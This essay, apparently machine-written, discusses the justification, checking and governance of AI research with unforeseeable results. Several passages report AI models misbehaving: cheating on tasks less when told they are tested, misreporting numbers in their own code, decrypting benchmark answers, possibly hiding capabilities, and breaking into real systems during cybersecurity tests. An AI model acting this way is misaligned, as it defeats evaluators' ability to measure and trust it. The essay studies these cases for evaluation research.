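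The weak point of the argument for seeking novelty is whether the discoveries will be useful. Almost all new things are useless, and searching for novelty worked so well in the maze partly because walls enclosed it, so a robot that kept going somewhere new had to reach the exit eventually. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, most of the advantage disappeared. The mathematical results of 2026 also fit the argument poorly, because OpenAI's models were working through a list of problems that people had posed. The goals were definite, though nobody had planned how the models would reach them.

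Even with definite goals, however, people can fail to list the possible outcomes. In October 2026, an OpenAI result showed that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes a number of steps that grows no faster than about n^2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch writes that he would then have predicted either a better exponent or a long silence, from which he would slowly conclude that 2.25 might be the best possible. The possibility of a proof that it was optimal never occurred to him, but OpenAI produced one the following month. If an expert can overlook one of three outcomes in a narrow mathematical question, nobody can put a probability on everything a general model might do.

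Polanyi's argument also depends on a condition that AI companies do not meet. The scientists he described could adjust to one another's work because they published their results and chose their own problems. A few companies now run the largest experiments, often in secret. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Every call* that when people asked him in November 2026 whether AI laboratories had broken the codes that protect the internet, he had some specific information he could not share and otherwise only "endless rumors". Companies come closer to Polanyi's picture when they let outsiders explore a finished model, but this supports open access to the model more than the decision to train it.

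The argument leaves out harmful uses of discoveries, such as the atomic bomb. If nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, nobody can foresee the harmful ones either. Polanyi and his successors give good reasons for not demanding a list of results in advance, but no reason to think that the results will be good.

### Checking a result without trusting its source

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea from how they show it to be true. Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and that doesn't count against the idea if experiments support it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks. He argues that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in itself, but need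 not be a problem when they use it only to decide where to look.

His first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot partly by geometric quantities, such as the volume of a space associated with it, and partly by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected a connection but had only a vague idea what it could be. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would have achieved 25 per cent. So there was probably something to find. They then measured which inputs affected the network's predictions most, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians built a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They tested the conjecture on specially constructed knots, which broke it, and revised it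 into a statement they could prove:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume × (injectivity radius)^(−3)

Here c is a constant, and the injectivity radius is another geometric quantity. The proof does not involve the network, so the theorem holds regardless of what anyone thinks of neural networks.

Duede's other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks will strike. Methods are usually judged by the chance that they give a higher score to a randomly chosen place that had an aftershock than to one that did not, so guessing achieves 0.5. The best existing theory achieved 0.583, and a neural network achieved 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities and found that three of these, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. The network's accuracy was a reason to look for a better theory,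 but that theory had to be justified independently of the network. This requirement proved sensible, because Mignan and Broccardo showed in 2019 that a formula with two adjustable numbers could match the network's score.

In both cases, people provided the justification. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 extend the argument because an AI model provided both the discovery and the justification.

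The theorem concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, each product multiplies one entry from every row, with no two entries from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but the determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps grows only like a fixed power of the number of rows. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication. His conjecture is equivalent to the claim that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, differ. VP is roughly the class of formulas that have a shortcut of this kind, and VNP contains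 all of VP as well as the permanent.

Anthropic published a proof on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI published another the same day. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow gives Anthropic's bound on the number of steps, which one can rewrite as

steps ≥ n^(k × (log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant k and large enough n. The exponent itself keeps growing with n, though slowly, so the number of steps eventually exceeds n^2, n^10 and every other fixed power.

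张 (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*) that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The translation was complete before any mathematician had gone through the whole proof by hand. Aaronson notes that the Lean check certifies the result to a much higher standard than journals normally require.

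Nobody can follow how Claude's billions of weights arrived at the proof, but this does not matter for the truth of the theorem. Duede writes that opacity blocks justification when the reasons for a finding lie in a network's internal logic. The reasons for VP ≠ VNP are all in the proof. If Claude had just answered "true", mathematicians would have had only its track record to go on. The method was also a surprise. For two decades, researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory had been preparing to use advanced geometry on this kind of problem, and Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it.

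In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch points out that someone may still state a theorem wrongly when translating it into Lean, which will then verify something other than what people intended. Catching such an error requires careful reading of the statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

The argument is as strong as any of the five, but it applies to few cases, because most of what people want from a model does not come with a proof. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque network cannot check it line by line, and Duede thinks that in such cases only an explanation of the network would be enough. Doboszewski and Elder are less strict, and would trust an opaque method in astronomy if its training data covered a wide range of possibilities, if its users kept track of its biases, and if it had first worked on problems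 that other methods can already answer. They would distrust a discovery that rested mainly on machine learning unless there was independent evidence for it or a separate argument that the method was reliable.

Checking a result can justify believing it, but can't show that training the model was a wise decision, because nobody had the result when they made that decision. Similarly, a winning lottery ticket doesn't show that buying lottery tickets is a good investment.

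### The mathematicians' complaint

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration that Tao signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared on 11 September 2026, about ten weeks before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to treating the solutions as the goal. In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas need.

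Famous mathematical problems served as markers of progress because people could not solve them without new ideas. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that someone had gained an insight. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution and connecting it with what they already knew, until students could learn it from a textbook. Once a machine can produce a solution that no person understands, a solution is no longer a reliable sign that someone has gained an insight.

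By October, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, almost none of the proofs OpenAI had just released had yet been understood by any human. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, on which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 14 years to read it.

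The complaint is older than these proofs. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, written in June, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write an earlier declaration and says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces the idea to William Thurston, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

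Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about the goal but thinks they blame the wrong thing. He says universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they published, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming so good at producing them.

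Nguyen is right that mathematicians never understood everything they used, but understanding is more useful than the word "luxury" suggests. After VP ≠ VNP was proved, the obvious next question was whether the same method could settle P versus NP. Because Fortnow had looked at how the proof works, he could answer that the method gives no technique for the full power of ordinary computation. Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but it cannot show where else the idea might apply. Understanding may also come later, and with less effort than the medallists fear, since Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the unique games proof and got one.

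Duede explains when people may believe a result from an opaque source, while the medallists ask what such a result is worth to them, so their declaration does not really contradict him. In terms of the bet, they think AI companies have overestimated the gain of 100.

### Finding dangers in the laboratory first

People who work on AI safety often say that if a dangerous capability is going to appear, they would rather discover it in a controlled test than read about it in the news. This justifies a search only if the danger exists or will appear whether or not anyone looks for it. The search must also find the danger before it does harm, people must act on the finding, and the search must cause less harm than it prevents.

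Suppose a hazard has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, which is an expected loss of 100. If early discovery lets people halve that expected loss, a search for the hazard reduces it by 50. If the search also has a 1 per cent chance of causing the same loss, it adds 10 to the expected loss and is still clearly worthwhile. But if people learn of the hazard and carry on as before, the search only adds the 10.

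Cryptography is a good example. Aaronson wrote on 27 November 2026 that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking that posed no imminent danger to systems in use. He also thought it would take astonishing luck for every current code to survive AI systems that are now better at mathematics than people. A laboratory that finds a weakness first can warn the people who rely on the code, which a criminal would not do, and keep the method secret while they replace it.

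The example is so favourable because any weakness in an existing code is already there, and anybody could find it. A model's dangerous capability, such as the ability to break codes, does not exist until training creates it. Training a model to find out whether it would be dangerous makes sense only if someone else would soon have trained a similar one, so for capabilities this argument depends on the claim that others will do the work anyway.

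It is also doubtful that people will act on what they find. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have listed AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving a Millennium Prize problem among the signs that should make everyone panic. He thinks these signs have now appeared, and that many people have responded by naming new ones. If he is right, early discovery may prevent much less than half of the loss.

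This argument for action is good where it applies, but it is a much stronger reason to study an existing model closely than to build a more capable one to study.

### If others will do the work anyway

Recent evidence supports the last argument, that someone else would do the work anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, after the problem had been open for more than 40 years. If either company had not worked on it, the world would probably have had a proof at about the same time. A company might conclude that going ahead does no harm, and that leaving the work to someone less careful would be foolish.

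If a rival will create the same dangers, it will also deliver the same benefits. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will complete the project in the example whatever this laboratory does. The laboratory then adds only a tenth of the expected gain of 5, or 0.5, but the project's cost is still 1, so its net value to the world falls from 4 to −0.5. Researchers therefore cannot consistently argue both that the work must go on because it will cure diseases and that stopping would make no difference because others would do it.

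The added danger of repeating research isn't always as small as the added benefit. If the danger comes from knowledge, such as a published method for breaking a code, a second discovery adds little to it. But if the experiment itself is dangerous, as when a model might escape from a test environment, every laboratory that runs it adds a new chance of an accident. Doing the work twice then doubles the risk of an accident for very little extra gain. A company may still profit from the work, because being first brings customers and prestige, but that is a reason only for the company.

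In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams considered the argument that if you refuse to do harmful research, someone worse will do it. He imagined George, a chemist who needs a job and is offered one developing chemical weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that comparing outcomes didn't settle whether George should accept, because it leaves out that George himself would be doing the work. Someone who cares only about outcomes won't be persuaded by this, and can reply that George might slow the research down.

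The best justification available to an AI company is that it may be more careful than its rivals, and that a careful leader may influence what they do. This justification requires some evidence that leading changes how rivals behave. If they carry on as before, the company has only added one more laboratory to the race. The claim that others will do the work anyway can also be partly self-fulfilling. If each company continues only because it expects the others to, the claim stays true only as long as they do not agree to stop.

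## How unexpected results are checked

Even a well-justified search can produce a false result. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof, but no program can certify that a model has an unexpected capability, so researchers have to establish this by experiment. They often start from one odd output. That output may be a fluke, the answer may have been in the training data, or the effect may disappear when someone rewords the prompt.

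### From an odd output to an accepted finding

One surprising behavior of transformers, copying, went from an anecdote to a research finding. Holtzman and colleagues trace it to Al-Rfou and colleagues, who observed in 2019 that transformers correctly reused unfamiliar names from earlier in a text. To test this, researchers first had to define copying narrowly, as producing a sequence that appears in the model's current input.

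A model can also predict a name correctly because the name appeared in its training data, so a fair test of copying uses random sequences, which almost certainly did not. Howe measured how much better models predict such a sequence when it is repeated, and counted a model as copying if repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 units, which makes the correct tokens about seven times more probable. In the first version of the artificial language used for the small models, a model could succeed by relying on a token's position without recognising any pattern. A trial run revealed this flaw, and Howe then varied the distance between repeats.

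Researchers also need to test a result with different prompts and on other models. Baherwani and colleagues found that when copying appeared in training depended on the prompt. Biderman and colleagues warn that a behaviour found in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data, and that even broad findings can change with the seed. They add that researchers often study models trained on at least 90 per cent English text and then describe the results as facts about language models in general.

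The last step is to predict a case that nobody has examined. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Howe likewise predicted that OLMo, a family of open models the project had not studied before, would learn to attend to the previous token before learning to copy. The prediction held for both generations of OLMo. After a billion tokens of training, one model had the attention pattern but could not yet copy.

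Other surprising findings are hard to check. In 2022 Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis suggested that the image generator DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary of nonsense words that stood for particular kinds of picture. Holtzman and colleagues point out that this is hard to refute, because if one word fails to produce the expected picture, a defender can say that people misread that word and that the vocabulary still exists. To be testable, the claim needed a definition that some result could contradict.

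Leaked answers can mislead researchers even when the definition is good. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, but its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code repositories, where a model may come across them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Scores obtained in these ways don't measure how well a model searches, though the researchers did discover another unplanned behaviour.

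### Why benchmarks seldom discover a behaviour

A benchmark score shows how well a model does a task, but not how the model does it. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Systems could do well on it after reading only the second sentence. Image-captioning systems mentioned objects that were not in the picture, and standard scoring rules rewarded them because the invented details resembled the wording of the reference captions.

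Their formal definition of a behaviour helps to explain why. A rule B, which predicts some feature of a model M's output from the input alone, is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what the model will do:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows what the rule predicts. Their difference, I, is called mutual information.

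Suppose a model writes a summary 80 per cent of the time when the prompt ends in "TL;DR", and never otherwise. How much information this rule gives about whether the output is a summary depends on how common such prompts are.

| Prompts ending in "TL;DR" | Uncertainty without the rule | Uncertainty with the rule | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 1% | 0.067 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.06 bits |
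| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a benchmark whose designers never thought of "TL;DR". The rule is still true of the model, but it carries no information about the model's answers on that benchmark, so no analysis of those answers could reveal it.

Once people have noticed a behaviour, they can combine it with existing tasks to make new tests, as Holtzman and colleagues did with hidden messages. They present a poem by GPT-4 in which the first letters of the lines spell "pooch", and a short program in which the first letters of the comments do the same. They say the examples needed significant human curation, and take this as a sign that GPT-4 did not yet fully have the capability.

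### Exploratory and confirmatory standards

Curated examples can make a weak capability look strong. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one success to show.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research in March 2023, described tests of an early version of GPT-4 before its release. The team asked it, for example, to draw a unicorn by writing code and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They avoided standard benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen them in training, and they acknowledged that their own approach was subjective and informal. Critics commonly objected that the team had chosen which examples to show, and that outsiders could neither inspect the training data nor repeat the tests on the same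 version. The paper was useful as exploration, and many of the capabilities it described became ordinary in later models, but a collection of demonstrations could not support the claim in its title.

Researchers doing exploratory work need the freedom to try things and follow up odd results, but in confirmatory work they have to stick to the hypothesis they set out to test. It is misleading to present a hypothesis found in the data as if it had been held all along. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing in 1998, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose a researcher compares two models on 20 behaviours on which they do not differ, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. A reader who hears only about the comparison that gave a false alarm will think the risk was 5 per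 cent.

Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish a dated statement of the hypothesis, the test and the criterion for success before they collect the data, as Howe and Vaid did. Some evidence from medicine suggests that preregistration matters. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other practices also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

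One of Howe's methods for predicting grokking, the delayed learning that some small networks show, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a preregistered test on new training runs, it raised false alarms, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting changes made to the training rather than the approach of the capability. Howe also reports failed predictions, including one that the warning sign for copying would form in models trained on text without repetition. Reporting these failures gives readers more reason to trust the successes.

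Researchers can't preregister a result they didn't expect, but once they find it, they can preregister a test to check it. AI researchers have an advantage over historians, for example, because they can explore one set of outputs and then generate a new set for the test. But new outputs from the same model only show how that model behaves.

Practice has changed unevenly since 2023. Outside organisations now test some models before release and describe the terms of that testing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that it drafted its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. Criteria for success are often still vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model's biological capabilities did not cross the company's next threshold, but complains that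 nobody outside could tell what higher score would have crossed it. If developers do not set that score beforehand, they can always judge a result to be just short of the threshold.

### When a test finds nothing

A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, or because the testers did not manage to bring it out. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some capability, and their test would reveal it 60 per cent of the time if it were there. After a negative result, the chance that the model has it anyway is

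(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 15%

A second, independent test with the same result would lower this figure from about 15 per cent to about 6. But if both tests rely on the same weak prompting, they will tend to fail together, and the figure will stay close to 15.

The way a model is tested can determine whether it appears competent or appears to be guessing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 got 48 per cent right at low effort, which is no better than guessing, and 60 per cent at maximum effort. The benchmark is small, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so chance may account for part of the gap. On 18 pairs of proposals written in response to the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, because the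 models had been giving it too much weight.

Tests can also be too easy to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone. In its November summary, METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. That judgement rests partly on information from the developer.

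Models may also suspect that they are being tested. For Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in simulated situations, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

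A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). peralice calls the work very tentative, and changed the post's title after a reader's comment cast doubt on the original, in which peralice had called the model paranoid.

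peralice also came close to a false negative. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest on the wider benchmark that the few cases flagged as cheating looked like grading errors. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Evidence that models cheat less during tests doesn't prove that they hide capabilities, because cheating less is different from pretending to be incompetent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely in the company's models. It lists as limitations that such capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes.

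### Judging a proposal whose result is unknown

Funders have to decide on a project before there is any result to check. They usually ask experts. Baig and colleagues measured how much experts agree while building their benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

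| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the experts barely agreed on an ordinary pair of proposals, and discussion helped only when they were already confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated the 77 per cent by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other pair. The more common method, which requires one person to have scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

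The figure of 77 per cent therefore describes easy cases, not the general reliability of expert review. It may also understate how well experts can judge proposals. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One model also wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than those a funder receives.

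Other studies find a similar mixture of agreement and noise. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. They agreed least on whether an idea was sound. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated real papers higher than AI proposals on average, but one reviewer gave the idea behind a real 2026 paper 0 for soundness, rated it below two AI-written proposals and guessed that an AI had written it.

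Recordings of the TASTE discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Funders can reduce such errors by giving reviewers more time and choosing specialists. The largest share of disagreements, 23 per cent, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21 per cent came from different views of what matters in a proposal.

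Different expectations about the facts can count in a proposal's favour, because the experiment is meant to settle them. A yes-or-no result provides 1 bit of information if reviewers think both answers are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits on average if they are 95 per cent sure of the answer. A funder can therefore ask reviewers what they would conclude from each possible result, rather than whether the experiment will succeed. A proposal is weak if they would conclude the same thing from every result.

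Some journals publish registered reports, for which reviewers assess the question and the method before the researchers collect data. The journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared such reports with ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. The format suits confirmatory work best, but for exploratory work reviewers can still assess how the team will search, what it will record and how it will test anything it finds.

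### Good work that finds nothing

An exploratory project that finds no unexpected behaviour is still useful if the team reports exactly which models, prompts and tools it used and how many attempts it made. The claim that a model cannot do something is nearly always too strong, but a report that 200 attempts with particular tools all failed gives the next team something to improve on. A team should also decide beforehand when to stop, since otherwise it can keep going until it succeeds by chance, or stop as soon as the results suit it.

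A search must also be able to find its target, and the best evidence that it can is that it finds known cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that had mistakenly given them internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents makes the negative result much more credible, at least for incidents that resemble them.

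The fourth incident happened in January but was discovered only in August, which is a good reason to keep the records of a search that found nothing. People can later re-examine the records and retest stored models with better methods.

When there are no known cases, researchers can create some. They can train a capability into several models, hide it behind an unusual prompt, and ask a separate team to find it. If that team finds it in 18 of 20 models, its method has a detection rate of about 90 per cent for capabilities of that kind. In the earlier example, a negative result from such a method would reduce the 30 per cent suspicion to about 4 per cent instead of 15. The detection rate may be lower for capabilities that arise unplanned in training, since these may be harder to find than ones researchers put there.

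## When an experiment with an unforeseeable outcome may be run

After reviewers have judged a research plan and before testers can examine the finished model, somebody has to decide whether to start the training run, even though nobody can list the capabilities it will produce.

The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people must try to work out the effects of a powerful technology before they use it, because those effects may be enormous. Dupuy and Grinbaum accept this duty but think nobody can fulfil it. They write that setting off a complex process "both demands certain foreknowledge and prohibits it". They conclude that people have this duty anyway and cannot help breaking it, although moral philosophers usually hold that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

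The dilemma is less stark if researchers have duties they can fulfil, such as proceeding in small steps, watching what happens and keeping the power to stop, instead of a duty to foresee everything.

### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers have often applied the precautionary principle to unknown harms. Under a French law of 1995, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against a risk of serious and irreversible damage to the environment, provided their cost is acceptable.

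Dupuy and Grinbaum object that people can apply this principle only if they know that they are uncertain. Companies began selling CFCs as refrigerants in the early 1930s, and chemists worked out only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. For about forty years nobody could have taken precautions to protect the ozone layer, because nobody knew that CFCs might harm it. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that more research can reveal complications that leave people less certain than before.

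They also think the principle tends to turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where observed frequencies supply a probability, from uncertainty, where they do not. The principle was meant for uncertainty. But since the 1950s many decision theorists have followed Leonard Savage in letting people assign a personal probability to anything, which removes the distinction.

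AI developers have one advantage over the makers of CFCs. People have found so many unlisted capabilities in released models that every developer knows the next model will probably have some too. The demand for proportionate measures is harder to meet, because it requires knowing roughly how large the harm could be. Without that knowledge, a developer could end up forbidding every training run by planning for the worst conceivable harm, or allowing every run by counting only demonstrated harms.

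### Ongoing normative assessment

Dupuy and Grinbaum would replace the principle with a practice they call ongoing normative assessment. Everyone from individual research groups to the informed public would keep asking where a technology is heading and revise the answer as things change. They would aim for a picture of the future that is bad enough to repel people and credible enough to make them prevent it. A hopeful picture can also work if it encourages people to bring it about.

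This aim makes sense because forecasts about society can change what happens. A forecast of disaster may frighten people into preventing it. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that, more often, people know a disaster is coming and still do not believe it. They cite David Fleming, who found that communities tend to recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. Their example of the right attitude is John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not.

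The assessment is normative because people must also keep revising the standards by which they judge. Dupuy and Grinbaum contrast a bet with a car accident. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, it is right to bet on black, even if the next ball is white. But people judge a drunk driver who skids over a pedestrian crossing far more harshly if a child was on it, although the driver's actions were the same. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect people to judge the developers of new technologies by the outcome too.

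That may well be true, but it is a poor guide to a decision, since the driver was reckless in both cases. Similarly, a training run that ends without harm may still have been a bad risk. The proposal also has a practical gap, because Dupuy and Grinbaum explain that people should keep reconsidering but not which finding should make them stop. A laboratory could regularly and sincerely imagine a catastrophe and still start every planned run.

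### Technology as a social experiment

The ethicist van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, offers more definite conditions. He starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, society depends on it so heavily that change is difficult. Better forecasting helps but never removes all surprises, and it can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet.

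Van de Poel therefore treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Since it is an experiment whether or not people treat it as one, he wants them to run it deliberately and responsibly. He took the articles of three codes for experiments on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, sorted them under four principles of medical ethics, and adapted them into sixteen conditions.

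| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains. People monitor the experiment, are able and willing to change or stop it, contain its risks as far as reasonably possible, and scale it up deliberately. They keep it flexible, so that society does not get locked in, and avoid weakening society's resilience. |
| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Everyone knows who is responsible for what. |
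| Respecting autonomy | Those affected are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw from it. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, victims receive compensation. |

Democratic approval replaces the individual consent that doctors ask for. If everyone affected by a power station had to consent, one person could block it, however large the benefits. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist yet. Because that information may be missing, Van de Poel also leaves out any requirement that expected benefits outweigh expected risks.

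Most of these conditions make sense even when nobody knows what might go wrong, because people can still scale up slowly and keep the power to stop. Van de Poel describes the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, rather than as a checklist. That is sensible for a framework meant to cover many technologies, but it leaves room for a company to find an overriding reason in its own case. Some conditions are also hard to meet for AI. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and people who never use AI cannot withdraw from the risk that others will use it to attack computer systems.

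Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Stich, in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, calls the resulting debate the first wide public discussion in modern history of whether and how promising but potentially dangerous research should proceed. Nobody yet knew how reliable the proposed containment facilities would be. Scientists held back some experiments in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger. For some experiments they used weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The authorities relaxed the rules as experience accumulated without the feared accidents.

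Weakened bacteria offer some protection against unforeseen hazards, because a microbe that soon dies outside the laboratory is unlikely to spread, whatever gene it carries. AI developers have no close equivalent, because they want a model that can solve problems nobody has shown it how to solve, and such a model may also be able to get around its containment.

### When institutions are slower than models

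Small steps protect people only if they can learn from one step before taking the next. In 2021 Steinhardt estimated that a new AI capability takes between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. Even the full policy response to the coronavirus pandemic, he noted, took more than a year. He compared waiting to act until AI is part of society's infrastructure to repairing a rocket during takeoff instead of on the launchpad.

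Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also complains that political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

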